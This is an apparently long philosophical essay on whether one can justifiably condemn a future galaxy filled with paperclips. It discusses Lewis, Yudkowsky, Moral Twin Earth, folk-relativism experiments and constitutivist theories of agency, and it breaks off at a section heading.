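His main result shows that it can be far from sufficient. He considered a family of methods devised by Rudolf Carnap. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided evenly among the possible kinds of thing. Suppose a swan can be white or black, and the only swan anyone has seen is white. With λ = 2, there is one imaginary swan of each colour, so two of the three swans are white and the method gives a probability of 2/3 that the next will be white. With λ = 0, there is only the real swan, so the method gives a probability of 1.

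Lewis measured accuracy with a version of squared error and proved that, for any given body of evidence, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest, meaning that it recommends itself. When all the evidence points the same way, as it does after a single swan, that method is λ = 0, which immediately jumps to certainty. Lewis took this as a reason to look for more methods or a better measure of accuracy rather than to trust λ = 0. Changing the measure to ignore situations that the evidence has ruled out avoids the result, but it makes every one of Carnap's methods immodest, so immodesty can't help anyone choose between them.

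Self-endorsement is the counterpart of immodesty for values. An agent that judged other values better by its own standards would have a reason to adopt them, so its present values would not last. An agent that endorses its own values passes this test, but so does the paperclip machine, so passing it does not show that an agent's values are good.

### Reflection with the mind one has

Yudkowsky discusses the same problem for reasoning in general in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Someone believes that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of days. If she is asked why the future should resemble the past, she can only say that it always has. If every belief needs a justification, and so does every justification, the justifications seem to go on forever, go in a circle, or end in an assumption.

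Evidence alone does not settle what a person should believe, because what it supports depends on her prior assumptions. Yudkowsky gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn nine balls, three red and six white. If the urn-maker chose the proportion of red balls at random and that proportion never changes, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the eleven remaining balls are red, so the probability is 7/11. After the same nine draws, red is less likely than white under the first assumption and more likely under the second.

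A mind could apply assumptions of the second sort to everything. Yudkowsky calls such minds anti-inductors. The more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a method that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before, which is an excellent reason by their own standard.

Yudkowsky accepts the circularity. He examines his trust in induction and in Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) as he would examine anything else, by looking at how well they work and how his brain came to use them. He has to do this with his present mind, since even a decision to trust a computer program instead would be made by that mind. He thinks this is very different from declaring an assumption beyond question, because an assumption that remains open to examination can change. For instance, people once found Thor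 a simpler explanation of lightning than a set of equations, and they corrected their sense of simplicity by continuing to use and examine it.

He also contrasts his loop with plain circular logic. Suppose a sheet of paper carries two sentences: "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". Someone who believed the first would have to believe the second, but the sheet could just as well have given any other mass. Yudkowsky admits in *My Kind of Reflection* that he has not worked out the exact difference between this and a legitimate loop. The criterion about tests supplies part of it, because induction could count against itself if the regularities that people rely on began to break down, while the sheet of paper never could.

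Agreement with oneself is still no proof of being right. Yudkowsky illustrates this with maps in *No License To Be Human* (2008). If five people explore a city and draw accurate maps, the maps will agree because they all match the city. If one person sits at home with the blinds closed, invents a map and copies it four times, those five maps will also agree, but they will be useless. Human reflection works, he argues, because humans started with a rough instinct for induction that was good enough to improve itself. However long the anti-inductors reflect, they will only become more consistent in their anti-induction.

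The same essay draws a comparison with mathematical logic. Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, yields theorems through particular deductions about numbers. It doesn't include the general claim that whatever it proves is true. Adding that claim gives a stronger system, PA+1, which can prove some things that PA can't. But Self-PA, Yudkowsky's name for a system that includes this claim about its own proofs, can prove everything, including that 1 equals 2. Löb's theorem shows that if such a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Self-PA includes that if-then statement for every X, so it can prove every X.

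This is only an analogy, since people are not sets of axioms, but it fits the speaker's two arguments well. When she calls the galaxy terrible because nobody in it is alive, her argument is about the galaxy, just as a proof in PA is about numbers. If she instead argued that the galaxy must be terrible because it is bad by her values and her values are sound, she would be relying on a principle that could support any verdict she reached. Yudkowsky wants to avoid that principle, and for the same reason he refuses to define what is right as whatever humans approve of.

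### Whether the loop lets anything through

One objection to Yudkowsky's loop is that it would license any stable outlook. He says that he is lucky to have started with good instincts, but an anti-inductor could say the same. He answers that "they're wrong, I'm right", which he knows will sound indefensible. This answer is less arbitrary than it sounds, because he trusts induction specifically, not whatever method a mind happens to have. He never claimed that anti-induction would work for someone who adopted it. But his answer will persuade only people who already reason much as he does.

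Philosophers who study the reliability of the senses have faced this objection for decades. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston accepts some circular arguments. If the senses are in fact reliable, and if people can know things through them without first knowing that they are reliable, then people can use what they see to learn that their senses are reliable. But Alston saw that if crystal-gazing is reliable, a gazer can likewise use it to show that it is. Such an argument gives "a stone instead of bread", in his words, to someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

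Other philosophers think that he conceded too much. Richard Fumerton calls such attempts "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity", and Patrick Bondy argues that both Alston's defence of them and a later one by Michael Bergmann face serious difficulties. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, adds that if a source could be used to establish its own reliability, nobody would ever need independent evidence of it. He locates the circularity in beliefs that people justifiably hold without inferring them from anything else, and thinks it is a mistake to look for it in arguments at all.

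A stricter rule would avoid the problem: a source can give someone knowledge only if she already knows, without relying on that source, that it is reliable. But she would need a second source to find this out, and a third to check the second. Since she doesn't have infinitely many, she would eventually run out or return to one she had already used, so under this rule she would know nothing. It is also hard to assess all of one's sources from outside. Alston tried to do so by asking which practices it is rational to engage in, and Ernest Sosa by asking how well a person's beliefs fit together, but Markus Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that neither attempt succeeds.

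If the speaker may not use her values until something other than those values has justified them, then by the same standard the critic may not rely on her eyesight, and so can't claim to know that the galaxy contains paperclips. To reject the speaker's verdict but keep the astronomy, the critic needs a reason to hold values to a stricter standard than eyesight.

One plausible difference between beliefs and values is that mistaken beliefs tend to harm whoever holds them, while bad values may not. A forecaster who wrongly predicts a dry day gets wet. An anti-inductor who keeps eating the berries that have poisoned everyone so far will soon die, and Yudkowsky argues that natural selection would have eliminated such minds. A paperclip machine with accurate beliefs faces no comparable penalty for valuing paperclips and may do extremely well. A commenter on *No License To Be Human* asks whether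 Yudkowsky thinks that starting with good values is a gift in the same sense as starting with good methods of reasoning, or only looks like one to those who have the values. Yudkowsky says in the essay that the two cases are not exactly analogous. The comparison with belief shows that using one's values to judge worlds need not be circular, but it doesn't show that anything exposes bad values the way events expose false beliefs.

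Another commenter compares two baseball umpires. The first makes every difficult call in favour of the Yankees. The second always follows a rulebook he wrote himself, which tells him to favour the Yankees. The speaker may be like the second umpire. She cites the absence of life, not her own preferences, but perhaps only someone with her preferences would have put the absence of life in the rulebook. This complaint is serious, but the second umpire's reasoning from his rules to his calls isn't circular. The problem, if there is one, is where he got the rules.

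### Why the past seems to lead up to the present

Some people hope that history can provide the missing check on values. Over the centuries, many societies have abandoned slavery, extended rights to women, and stopped admiring wars of conquest. If values have been improving for so long, perhaps present values are fairly good and future values will be better still. The first conclusion could be used to defend present values, and the second to argue for deferring to the future.

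In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, the character Subhan argues that if people measure progress by how close past values were to their own, even values that changed at random would appear to have progressed. Holden Karnofsky reports in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that readers raised a similar objection to his attempt to anticipate better ethics. They said that future generations will judge the present harshly, just as people today judge the past, and that this reflects only random change.

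In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sets out a simple model in which a society has 26 values, labelled A to Z, each rated between −1 and +1. For example, one society might rate racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. In the random version of the model, each value drifts up or down with no preferred direction.

To put numbers on it, suppose that a coin toss moves each value up or down by 0.1 every century, and ignore the limits at −1 and +1. The tosses are independent and cancel out on average, so the expected squared change in one value after k centuries is k × 0.1², or 0.01k. For all 26 values together it is 0.26k. The same number of tosses separates the present from a society k centuries ago as from one k centuries ahead, so

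expected squared distance k centuries ago = expected squared distance k centuries from now = 0.26k

Looking back, the people of today find a distance of about 2.6 a thousand years ago, 1.3 five hundred years ago, and 0 now, so history seems to have been moving towards them. If they could look ahead, they would find 1.3 in five hundred years and 2.6 in a thousand. That would look like a long decline to them, but their descendants would see the same period as a steady improvement leading up to themselves.

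Measuring past values by their distance from one's own is therefore another test of progress that is very hard to fail. Values would seem to approach one's own over time whether they had improved or only drifted. Yudkowsky compares this to charting how different each past year was from the present, seeing the line fall towards zero, and extrapolating that the future will be even less different from the present than the present is.

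People don't always think that they are the moral high point of history. Schwitzgebel mentions the perennial complaint that the young fall short of their elders. Yudkowsky can imagine a wiser civilisation that regards chimpanzees as people and condemns our civilisation for how it treated them. He grants, though, that being able to imagine better values doesn't show that values have improved.

Better evidence would have to distinguish improvement in values from random drift. Schwitzgebel proposes surveying values across many cultures and centuries. If some values are correct and societies tend to find them, societies that reach those values should seldom abandon them for long, and societies that start far from them should tend to move in the same direction. Under random drift, no value should be hard to abandon, and different cultures should change in different directions.

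One long trend in one culture would not be enough. A commenter points out that a random walk might have momentum, meaning a step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. Such a walk could look purposeful for a very long time even though its direction was random. Schwitzgebel agrees, and says this is why comparisons between cultures may be more useful than comparisons within one. The cultures would also need to be fairly independent, because a hundred countries that copied their values from the same empire are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

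Even a real trend might have nothing to do with morality. Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that cultures are converging on liberal values, such as the moral equality of persons and opposition to gratuitous violence, and that this is evidence for moral realism. As Nathan Cofnas sets it out, the argument includes the claim that natural selection and culture can't explain the trend. Robin Hanson offers a rival explanation in *Testing Moral Progress*. Richer nations tend to hold these values, and he thinks wealth causes the values, as it causes roads and televisions. If he is right, the trend would have occurred whether or not the values were correct, and a change in economic conditions might reverse it. The book *Moral Teleology* claims that some mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. The argument from history needs a claim of this kind to connect the cause of the change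 with whatever makes the change good.

One can still say that the abolition of slavery was an improvement. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests that a judgement of progress needs plausible moral criteria and good evidence that a change met them. Someone who thinks it is terrible to own and beat people can point to what happened to the slaves, and she could have reached the opposite judgement if abolition had made their lives worse. Her judgement is a world verdict about two periods of history. The drift argument applies to the further claim that values must have improved because they now resemble hers, and equally to the critic who would defer to future values because history is on their side.

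### The critic's own rule

If no set of values can be justified by its own standards or by history, the critic may conclude that nobody has the right to condemn a future by values its inhabitants don't share. Bernard Williams criticised a similar argument, which he called vulgar relativism, in *Morality* (1972). The vulgar relativist says that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and infers that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn the values of another. But the "wrong" in this conclusion is meant to apply to how every society treats the others, and the premise rules out that use of the word.

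"Nobody may condemn that future" is also a value judgement. The paperclip machine doesn't accept it, and neither do most people who have ever lived. If people who don't share the speaker's values can dismiss her verdict on the galaxy, then the speaker, who doesn't share the critic's values, can dismiss the critic's rule and go on condemning that future. Yudkowsky notices something similar in people who respond to criticism of their religion by saying that science is based on faith too. It is odd that they say this as an accusation, since they usually think faith is a good thing.

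The critic can avoid the contradiction by giving up the rule and saying only that no verdict will persuade a mind with sufficiently different values. This is consistent and quite possibly true, but it is no reason to stop judging. She could also defend tolerance as a value of her own, because people who condemned strangers have often destroyed things worth keeping. That argument is respectable, but it depends on a judgment about which things were worth keeping.

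## What "bad" means when beings with different values use it

The critic also claims that the speaker's verdict only reports her own disapproval. Whether that is true depends on what words like "bad" and "terrible" mean. To test their meaning, suppose everyone took a pill that made them approve of torture. Would torture become good?

### The pill test

On the relational reading, "bad" means "disapproved of by the speaker's values", so whether "torture is bad" is true depends on the speaker's values, just as whether "it is raining here" is true depends on where the speaker is. After the pill, nobody would disapprove of torture, so nobody could correctly call it bad, and it would have become good.

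On the rigid reading, "bad" refers to the features that the speaker's actual values pick out, such as the victim's agony and helplessness. The pill would not make the rack hurt less, so torture would be just as bad, even if almost no one minded it.

Yudkowsky defends the rigid reading in *The Meaning of Right*, where he explains the difference with functions. A two-place function for "right" takes a person and a situation, and applies that person's standards to the situation. A one-place function takes only the situation. Yudkowsky uses "right" for a particular one-place function, whose result depends on whether the child lived, whether anyone else died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and a great deal more that nobody could write out in full. The result doesn't depend on what he wants. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill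 them, but killing them would still not be right.

A judgement of this sort can be true even though nothing has a physical tag marked "right". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that automatically sees every group of objects as having a "remainder-ness", which is in fact the remainder after dividing the number of objects by 5. A group of 17 pebbles has no 2 stamped on it, but its remainder is 2, and it would still be 2 if every such mind lost the ability to see it.

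The critic can revise the relational reading to give the popular answer about the pill by defining "bad" as "disapproved of by the values I have today". Today's values condemn torture even in a world where everyone has taken the pill, so torture there counts as bad. One has to ask what makes torture bad to distinguish this version from the rigid reading.

| Question | Relational | Relational, tied to today's values | Rigid |
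|---|---|---|---|
| Is torture bad now? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be bad if everyone took the pill? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What makes it bad? | The speaker's disapproval | The speaker's disapproval today | What it does to the victim |

On both relational versions, someone who condemns the paperclip galaxy is describing her own values, and the critic is right to call that a report. On the rigid reading, she is describing the galaxy. Her values explain why "bad" means what it does when she uses it, just as the history of English explains why "seventeen" names the number 17. But her claim is no more about her values than a claim about 17 is about English.

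The philosopher Simon Blackburn reaches a similar answer even though he is an expressivist, which means he thinks that people who call cruelty wrong are expressing an attitude to it, not describing a property it has. He says that the victim's pain, not our attitude, makes cruelty wrong, and that cruelty would still be wrong if we all came to enjoy it. For Blackburn, this is itself a moral claim. On his view, someone who says that cruelty would be fine if we all approved of it is taking a rather nasty moral position, not making a neutral remark about language. That position implies that the victim's pain matters only if other people mind it.

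Blackburn treats this way of talking as something to explain, not as proof that moral facts exist independently of us. In a 1984 passage quoted in *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011), he sets philosophers the task of explaining and justifying "the realistic-seeming nature of our talk of evaluations".

Yudkowsky likewise denies that someone's disgust at interracial marriage is an argument against it, because there is no general rule to obey one's intuitions.

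Yudkowsky's own account is open to an old objection from G. E. Moore. Moore argued that whatever natural property someone offers as the meaning of "good", people can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. If "good" just named a list that included happiness, then "Is happiness good?" should be as empty as "Does 4 equal 4?" Yudkowsky accepts that it nearly is. He thinks it feels like a real question because people apply the list without being able to see it. That is plausible for happiness. For a disputed item, such as variety for its own sake, the question stays open because nobody knows everything on the list, or what would be on it after they had heard all the arguments that might change their mind.

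### The Pebblesorters

The rigid reading has an odd consequence when two species have different values. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, which are those with a prime number of pebbles. A Pebblesorter considers a heap of 38 an outrage and thinks splitting it into two heaps of 19 is worth dying for. It considers music pointless because music sorts no pebbles, and it would consider a galaxy full of happy people who didn't sort pebbles a waste.

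Yudkowsky writes "p-right" for what the Pebblesorters' word picks out. Humans and Pebblesorters can then agree on all of the following:

- Splitting the heap of 38 is p-right.
- Splitting it is not right, only a harmless way to spend an afternoon.
- Saving a child from a train is right.
- Saving the child is not p-right, unless the child sorts pebbles.

Yudkowsky denies that humans and Pebblesorters disagree about a common subject. They want different things and will act differently, but neither has a false belief about what the other is talking about. He thinks humans are better than Pebblesorters, because humans care about sentient lives. He adds that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans, and that he has no reason to care about being p-better.

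In *No License To Be Human*, Yudkowsky refuses to call the human standard "h-right". The prefix would suggest that saving the child is right because humans favour it, which is the relational reading again. It would also suggest that there is a separate, unprefixed "right", belonging to no species, by which one could compare the human kind with the Pebblesorter kind. He thinks the unprefixed word already has a meaning, and that he has been using it in that sense all along.

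The paperclip galaxy is likewise both terrible and clip-excellent. The machine need not have miscounted anything or overlooked the missing people, because it isn't trying to find out what is terrible.

### The same speech in another language

Several readers objected that this was just relativism stated more politely. One correctly observed that the whole argument still works if a Pebblesorter makes it. A Pebblesorter could truthfully say that splitting the heap of 38 is p-right, that it would be p-right even if a pill made every Pebblesorter prefer music, and that the number of pebbles makes it p-right, not anyone's attitude. The anti-inductors can likewise defend their way of reasoning in their own terms.

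Whether this is relativism depends partly on the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) notes that people understand the term in a variety of ways. Yudkowsky isn't a relativist in the sense of thinking that the same claim can be true for one person and false for another. In his view, "Saving the child is right" is true, and a Pebblesorter who learned English would have to say so. But he looks very much like a relativist in the sense of thinking that the only standards that rank human values above Pebblesorter values are ones that one side already holds.

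I think the objectors are right that the speaker and the paperclip machine are in symmetrical positions, but wrong that this turns her verdict into a report about herself. A chess player and a draughts player can each explain what makes a move a winning one without describing themselves. But the symmetry does show how little the rigid reading gives the speaker. It answers the charge that she is only talking about herself, but it gives her no advantage over the paperclip machine, which can give the same answer.

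Another reader objected that the point of morality is to settle conflicts between groups with different interests, and that if humans and Pebblesorters are merely discussing different things, the stronger side will win. That may well be true, and unwelcome, but it is a prediction about conflict with Pebblesorters, not an objection to what "right" means. Human values also cover how to treat beings who don't share them. Someone else in the same discussion thought it would be wrong to destroy or reprogram the Pebblesorters if we met them, and added that we should watch out in case they thought it p-right to reprogram us.

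### Moral Twin Earth

It is easy to believe that humans and Pebblesorters aren't disagreeing, because sorting pebbles is so unlike anything people call morality. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a harder case in the early 1990s.

They adapted it from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ, a chemical different from H₂O, and the inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers conclude that their word means something different from ours because it refers to a different substance. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling says "Water is not H₂O", they are both right, and they can resolve their argument by testing the two liquids.

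Some moral realists, notably Richard Boyd, proposed that moral words work in a similar way. On Boyd's view, "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word, perhaps a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship and health. Horgan and Timmons asked what this implies about Moral Twin Earth. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*'s version of the case, people on Earth apply "good" to what maximises net happiness, while Twin Earthlings apply it to what they can will as a universal law, and resent anyone who acts otherwise. In both places the word guides decisions and feelings in the same way.

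Suppose an Earthling says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it would not. They seem to disagree, and they would still disagree about whether to kill the person even if they learned that one word tracks happiness and the other tracks universal laws. Yet if the words refer to different properties, both speakers may be right, as in the case of water. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the two words mean the same thing, and that theories like Boyd's wrongly imply that the two sides are "talking past one another rather than disagreeing".

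The argument threatens Yudkowsky's theory as well as Boyd's. If "right" names whatever the speaker's values pick out, and the Twin Earthlings' values pick out something else, then their "right" means something different, "t-right", and Yudkowsky would have to say that they, like the Pebblesorters, don't disagree with us. Horgan and Timmons use the case to support noncognitivism, the family of views that includes Blackburn's expressivism. If moral claims express attitudes to what people do, the two sides disagree because one is for the killing and the other is against it.

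Whether two communities disagree or are just talking about different things seems to depend partly on how similar they are. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an action "right" only if it involves a good deal of cardiovascular activity, and "permissible" when it involves going to the gym. These people seem to be talking about exercise. The Pebblesorters fall somewhere between the gym-goers and the Twin Earthlings. They use their word for something no human would call moral, but they also use it to deliberate, and they feel strongly about what it describes and would die for it. A reader who focuses on the pebbles will probably say that the Pebblesorters don't disagree with us, but their willingness to die may make other readers less sure.

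### Replies

One reply is to accept, despite our intuitions, that the two communities do not disagree. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several critics recommend this reply to realists. Yudkowsky already says the same about the Pebblesorters. It is harder to say about a community that argues about the welfare of persons and takes its conclusions as seriously as we take ours.

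Others question the intuition itself. Jorn Sonderholm tried to show that it is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. David Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that the example is underdescribed and loses its force once someone fills in the details. He also suggests that taking its stipulations seriously gives us reason to revise our first impression. This seems fair to me. The story stipulates that the two words track different properties, but relies on our reaction to people who sound just like human beings having an ordinary argument. When human beings argue about killing one to save five, we usually assume that more reflection might lead them to agree.

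Merli's remaining proposal is a compromise in which realists keep their account of moral judgements but treat the final "ought", with which a person decides what to do, as an expression of attitude. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling might then make true statements about different properties and still clash over that final "ought".

Elliott and Isserow go further and deny that disagreement has any direct connection with meaning. On their view, two people can disagree without using a word in the same sense or contradicting what the other asserts, because disagreement depends on the attitudes behind the words. This reply fits the paperclip galaxy well. The speaker and the machine may share no moral concepts, but they are in deep conflict because one opposes turning the stars into paperclips and the other favors it.

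A drawback of this account is that a clash of attitudes doesn't by itself show that somebody is wrong, as an ordinary factual disagreement does. If the speaker and the machine disagree only in attitude, she can oppose it with complete sincerity, but she can't infer from their disagreement that it has made a mistake.

In *Copping out on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (2000) reply to David Copp, who tried to defend realists like Boyd against their argument. They say that his efforts only show how deep the difficulties are. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord calls their argument a serious challenge to views like his own, though he thinks it is ultimately mistaken.

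### Which concept to go by

Suppose the rigid reading is correct and the Twin Earthlings have a different concept, t-right. A thoughtful person who learned this might want to know which concept she should follow. Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) is about whether she can ask that question.

The question of what she should do is easy to answer in either sense of "should", but the answers conflict. In her own sense, she should do what is right, while in the Twin Earthlings' sense, she t-should do what is t-right. Each concept favors its own use, just as each of Lewis's consumer magazines recommends itself. She wanted to ask which concept to follow, but every word she might use to ask that seems to belong to one side or the other.

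Yudkowsky answers that he follows the human standard because it is right. If the rigid reading is correct, his answer is true, and he would say that no other question remains. Many people will feel that one does, but they can't state it without using somebody's "should". This may mean that it was never a real question, or only that our language has no words for it. Eklund takes the puzzle as a challenge for anyone who hopes that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. The answers realists have offered depend on there being a standard that belongs to nobody in particular.

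This puzzle need not stop someone from judging a future world. She has to decide what to do about the paperclip galaxy, and she will decide with the concepts she has. Leaving the question unanswered doesn't change her verdict, but it does mean she can't hope for a neutral word that would also oblige the machine.

### What people say about aliens

The dispute over Moral Twin Earth relies on what ordinary speakers would say, and psychologists have asked them. Earlier studies suggested that most people think moral questions have one correct answer. In a study by Shaun Nichols, John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it isn't. About 78% of participants said that one of the two was right and the other wrong.

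Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that people answered this way because they pictured John and Fred as neighbours. People who agree that January is a winter month may sound as if they think it is winter everywhere, until someone mentions Australia. So the researchers varied who was disagreeing. Participants read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive, and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby. A classmate of the participant considers these acts wrong. Someone else considers them permissible, and that person is one of the following:

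- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college
- a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The experiment is especially relevant here because the Pentars closely resemble the Pebblesorters and the paperclip machine.

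In the first study, with 223 students in New York, each participant saw only one of the three judges. A later study showed all three to 61 students in Charleston, in case people would be embarrassed by the inconsistency once they saw it. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the procedure with 615 American adults, each of whom saw one judge and one of the two crimes. The average ratings were:

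| Study | Same culture | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2011 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Charleston, 2011 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| American adults, 2021 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The pattern held each time, although participants disagreed a good deal. In New York the standard deviations were all above 2 on a 7-point scale. The pattern was weaker among 151 students in Singapore, where the judge's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 16% in New York. Another 118 students saw versions in which the killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian. Their nationality made no overall difference, so participants were responding more to who was judging the act than to who had done it.

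They were also not relativists about everything. Among 88 students at Duke University, the average was 3.3 when a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about moral matters, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, and 5.5 when they disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

A final study of 90 Duke students tested what people meant by "wrong". On moral questions, participants tended to deny that one of the two beliefs must be incorrect (2.93), but they were more inclined to say that someone must lack a good reason for his belief (4.4). This combination is odd for a relativist, because if the Mamilon's belief is true by his own tribe's values, he would seem to have an excellent reason for it.

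In the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), Knobe summarised his team's hypothesis that the more people truly engage with other perspectives, the more they turn towards relativism.

Sousa and colleagues suggest instead that participants may have assumed the alien had misunderstood what happened. A Pentar who feels no pain might not realise that the passerby objected to the knife, and would then be judging a different act. Participants were indeed much less likely to assume that the Pentar understood this (3.4 out of 7) than that Sam did (5.7). But when the researchers controlled for these assumptions, the Pentar still lowered the ratings, so the assumptions did not account for the whole effect.

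They then rewrote the story so that the victim was plainly innocent and unwilling, and described the alien in different ways to 238 people. When the alien neither felt pain nor understood that humans dislike being stabbed, 48% said that only the human judge was correct. When it felt no pain but did understand, 70% said so, close to the 74% for an alien that both felt pain and understood. The second alien resembles the paperclip machine, which could know that people hate being stabbed.

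Neither set of results shows which reading of "bad" people use. A relativist would say "both could be right" about the Pentar, but so would Yudkowsky, since he thinks that such beings are talking about something else. The stories also give the alien's opinion in English, without telling participants that the alien has a word of its own. A participant who reads that the alien thinks the stabbing is "NOT wrong" will naturally take "wrong" in her own sense, and in that sense the alien's opinion is false on the rigid reading too.

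People may not have a single settled view of whether morality is objective or relative. Moss et al. (2025) describe evidence that individuals treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and that context affects their answers. In *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), people who rejected universal moral truths still tended to regard highly atypical positions as mistaken, a stricter judgment than the simple relational reading allows.

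Sousa and colleagues came closest to the pill test in a study of 254 adults. In one scenario, a Mamilon father suffocates his healthy child because he finds the child unattractive, and his whole tribe accepts the practice. 92% of participants agreed that this is wrong "independent of any prevailing cultural norms". Only 37% agreed when the child was instead dying in pain from a contagious disease. So the tribe's approval did not make killing a healthy child acceptable to most participants, but the child's condition strongly affected their judgment. The researchers did not ask whether the killing would still be wrong if the participants themselves came to approve of it.

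## Attempts to find a standard outside every value system

On the rigid reading, the speaker can truly call the paperclip galaxy terrible, and the machine can truly call it clip-excellent. A standard that belonged to neither of them could decide between these judgments. Philosophers have looked for one in moral truths that hold whatever anyone values, in the nature of agency, and in what perfectly informed agents would all want. A blogger known as Roko looked for one in the goals that almost every agent finds useful.

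### Truths that hold whatever anyone values

For a moral realist, the outside standard is the moral truth. Derek Parfit defends a strong form of realism in *On What Matters* (2011). He thinks there are truths about what people have reason to want, and that these truths are not facts about anyone's psychology. In his view, everyone has a reason to avoid agony because of what it is like, even people who don't care about avoiding it.

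Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons*, is a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will want it to stop when it comes. Parfit thinks this preference is still irrational, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

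The paperclip machine might be like this man. It could have every fact right and reason perfectly from its goal, yet be wrong about what matters.

But realism alone isn't enough to reach that verdict. Realism is the claim that some moral truths hold independently of everyone's attitudes, which leaves open what those truths are. It is consistent even with paperclips being the only good thing. Parfit reaches a verdict by adding judgements such as "agony is bad", which he thinks people can recognise as true when they reflect. On his view, the standard doesn't depend on anyone's values, but people have to make some value judgements to apply it.

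David Enoch offers two arguments for realism in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). The first starts from deliberation. Someone seriously deciding whether to leave her job is looking for the right answer, and she can't do this while believing there isn't one. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons are indispensable to explaining what they observe. Enoch argues that being indispensable to deliberation is just as good a reason to believe in something. An obvious objection is that needing something doesn't make it exist. Enoch replies that explanation has the same problem, since nothing guarantees that the universe is explicable.

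Enoch's second argument concerns conflicts. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, neither should insist on getting her way just because the preference is hers. They should take turns or toss a coin. But if one of them wants to do something cruel, the other shouldn't offer to toss a coin. Enoch concludes that moral convictions can't be mere preferences, because if they were, we would have to compromise over them in the same way. By this reasoning, someone who merely prefers a different future for the galaxy should perhaps offer the machine half the stars. As Enoch acknowledges, the argument relies on a moral premise about when people should be impartial. The machine doesn't share that premise.

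### What every agent must aim at

Constitutivists hope to find a standard in the nature of action, without assuming any particular values. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house whether or not anyone cares about houses, because sheltering people is part of what makes something a house. If action also has a built-in aim, then everything that acts is subject to a standard it didn't choose.

Christine Korsgaard develops this idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In outline, the argument has four steps.

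1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so she needs reasons.
2. She gets her reasons from her conception of herself, for example as a mother, a teacher or a citizen.
3. She needs some such conception only because she is a creature that can't act without reasons. Korsgaard calls this her humanity. If she values anything, she must value her humanity too.
4. Reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so she must also value the humanity of others.

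Most of the controversy is about the last step, since it isn't obvious why a reason that depends on my humanity should have any authority over you. If the argument works, a reflective machine that killed people for their atoms would be violating a commitment of its own. The argument is less applicable to a galaxy in which nobody ever lived, because it concerns how agents should treat one another, and the speaker's complaint is partly that there is nobody there to treat well or badly.

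David Velleman's account of agency assumes much less. In *How We Get Along* (2009), he argues that agents aim to do what makes sense to them, and he describes the result as "kinda Kantian". People who have to make sense to one another will tend to develop roughly moral ways of living, though this isn't guaranteed. The machine that turns stars into paperclips does very well by this standard, because its goal is to make paperclips and it understands its own actions more completely than most agents ever do.

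Enoch attacked the whole approach in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency*. Even if Korsgaard is right about what action involves, the machine can concede that it is only a "shmagent", which lacks the required aim but is otherwise like an agent. A person who moves chess pieces according to the rules but has no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but that gives her no reason to start trying to win.

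Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that chess is a poor comparison. People can stop playing chess, but someone who asks why she should be an agent is already looking for a reason, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game is still no reason to care about winning it. Velleman and Ferrero's reply also works only against someone who asks the question, and the machine can take apart a planet without asking it.

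Even if constitutivism succeeded, its standard would lie inside every value system rather than outside them all. This may be an advantage, since nobody could dismiss the standard as somebody else's. But an aim general enough for the machine to share will probably permit it to make paperclips, and the machine may not have an aim specific enough to forbid that.

### What fully informed agents would agree on

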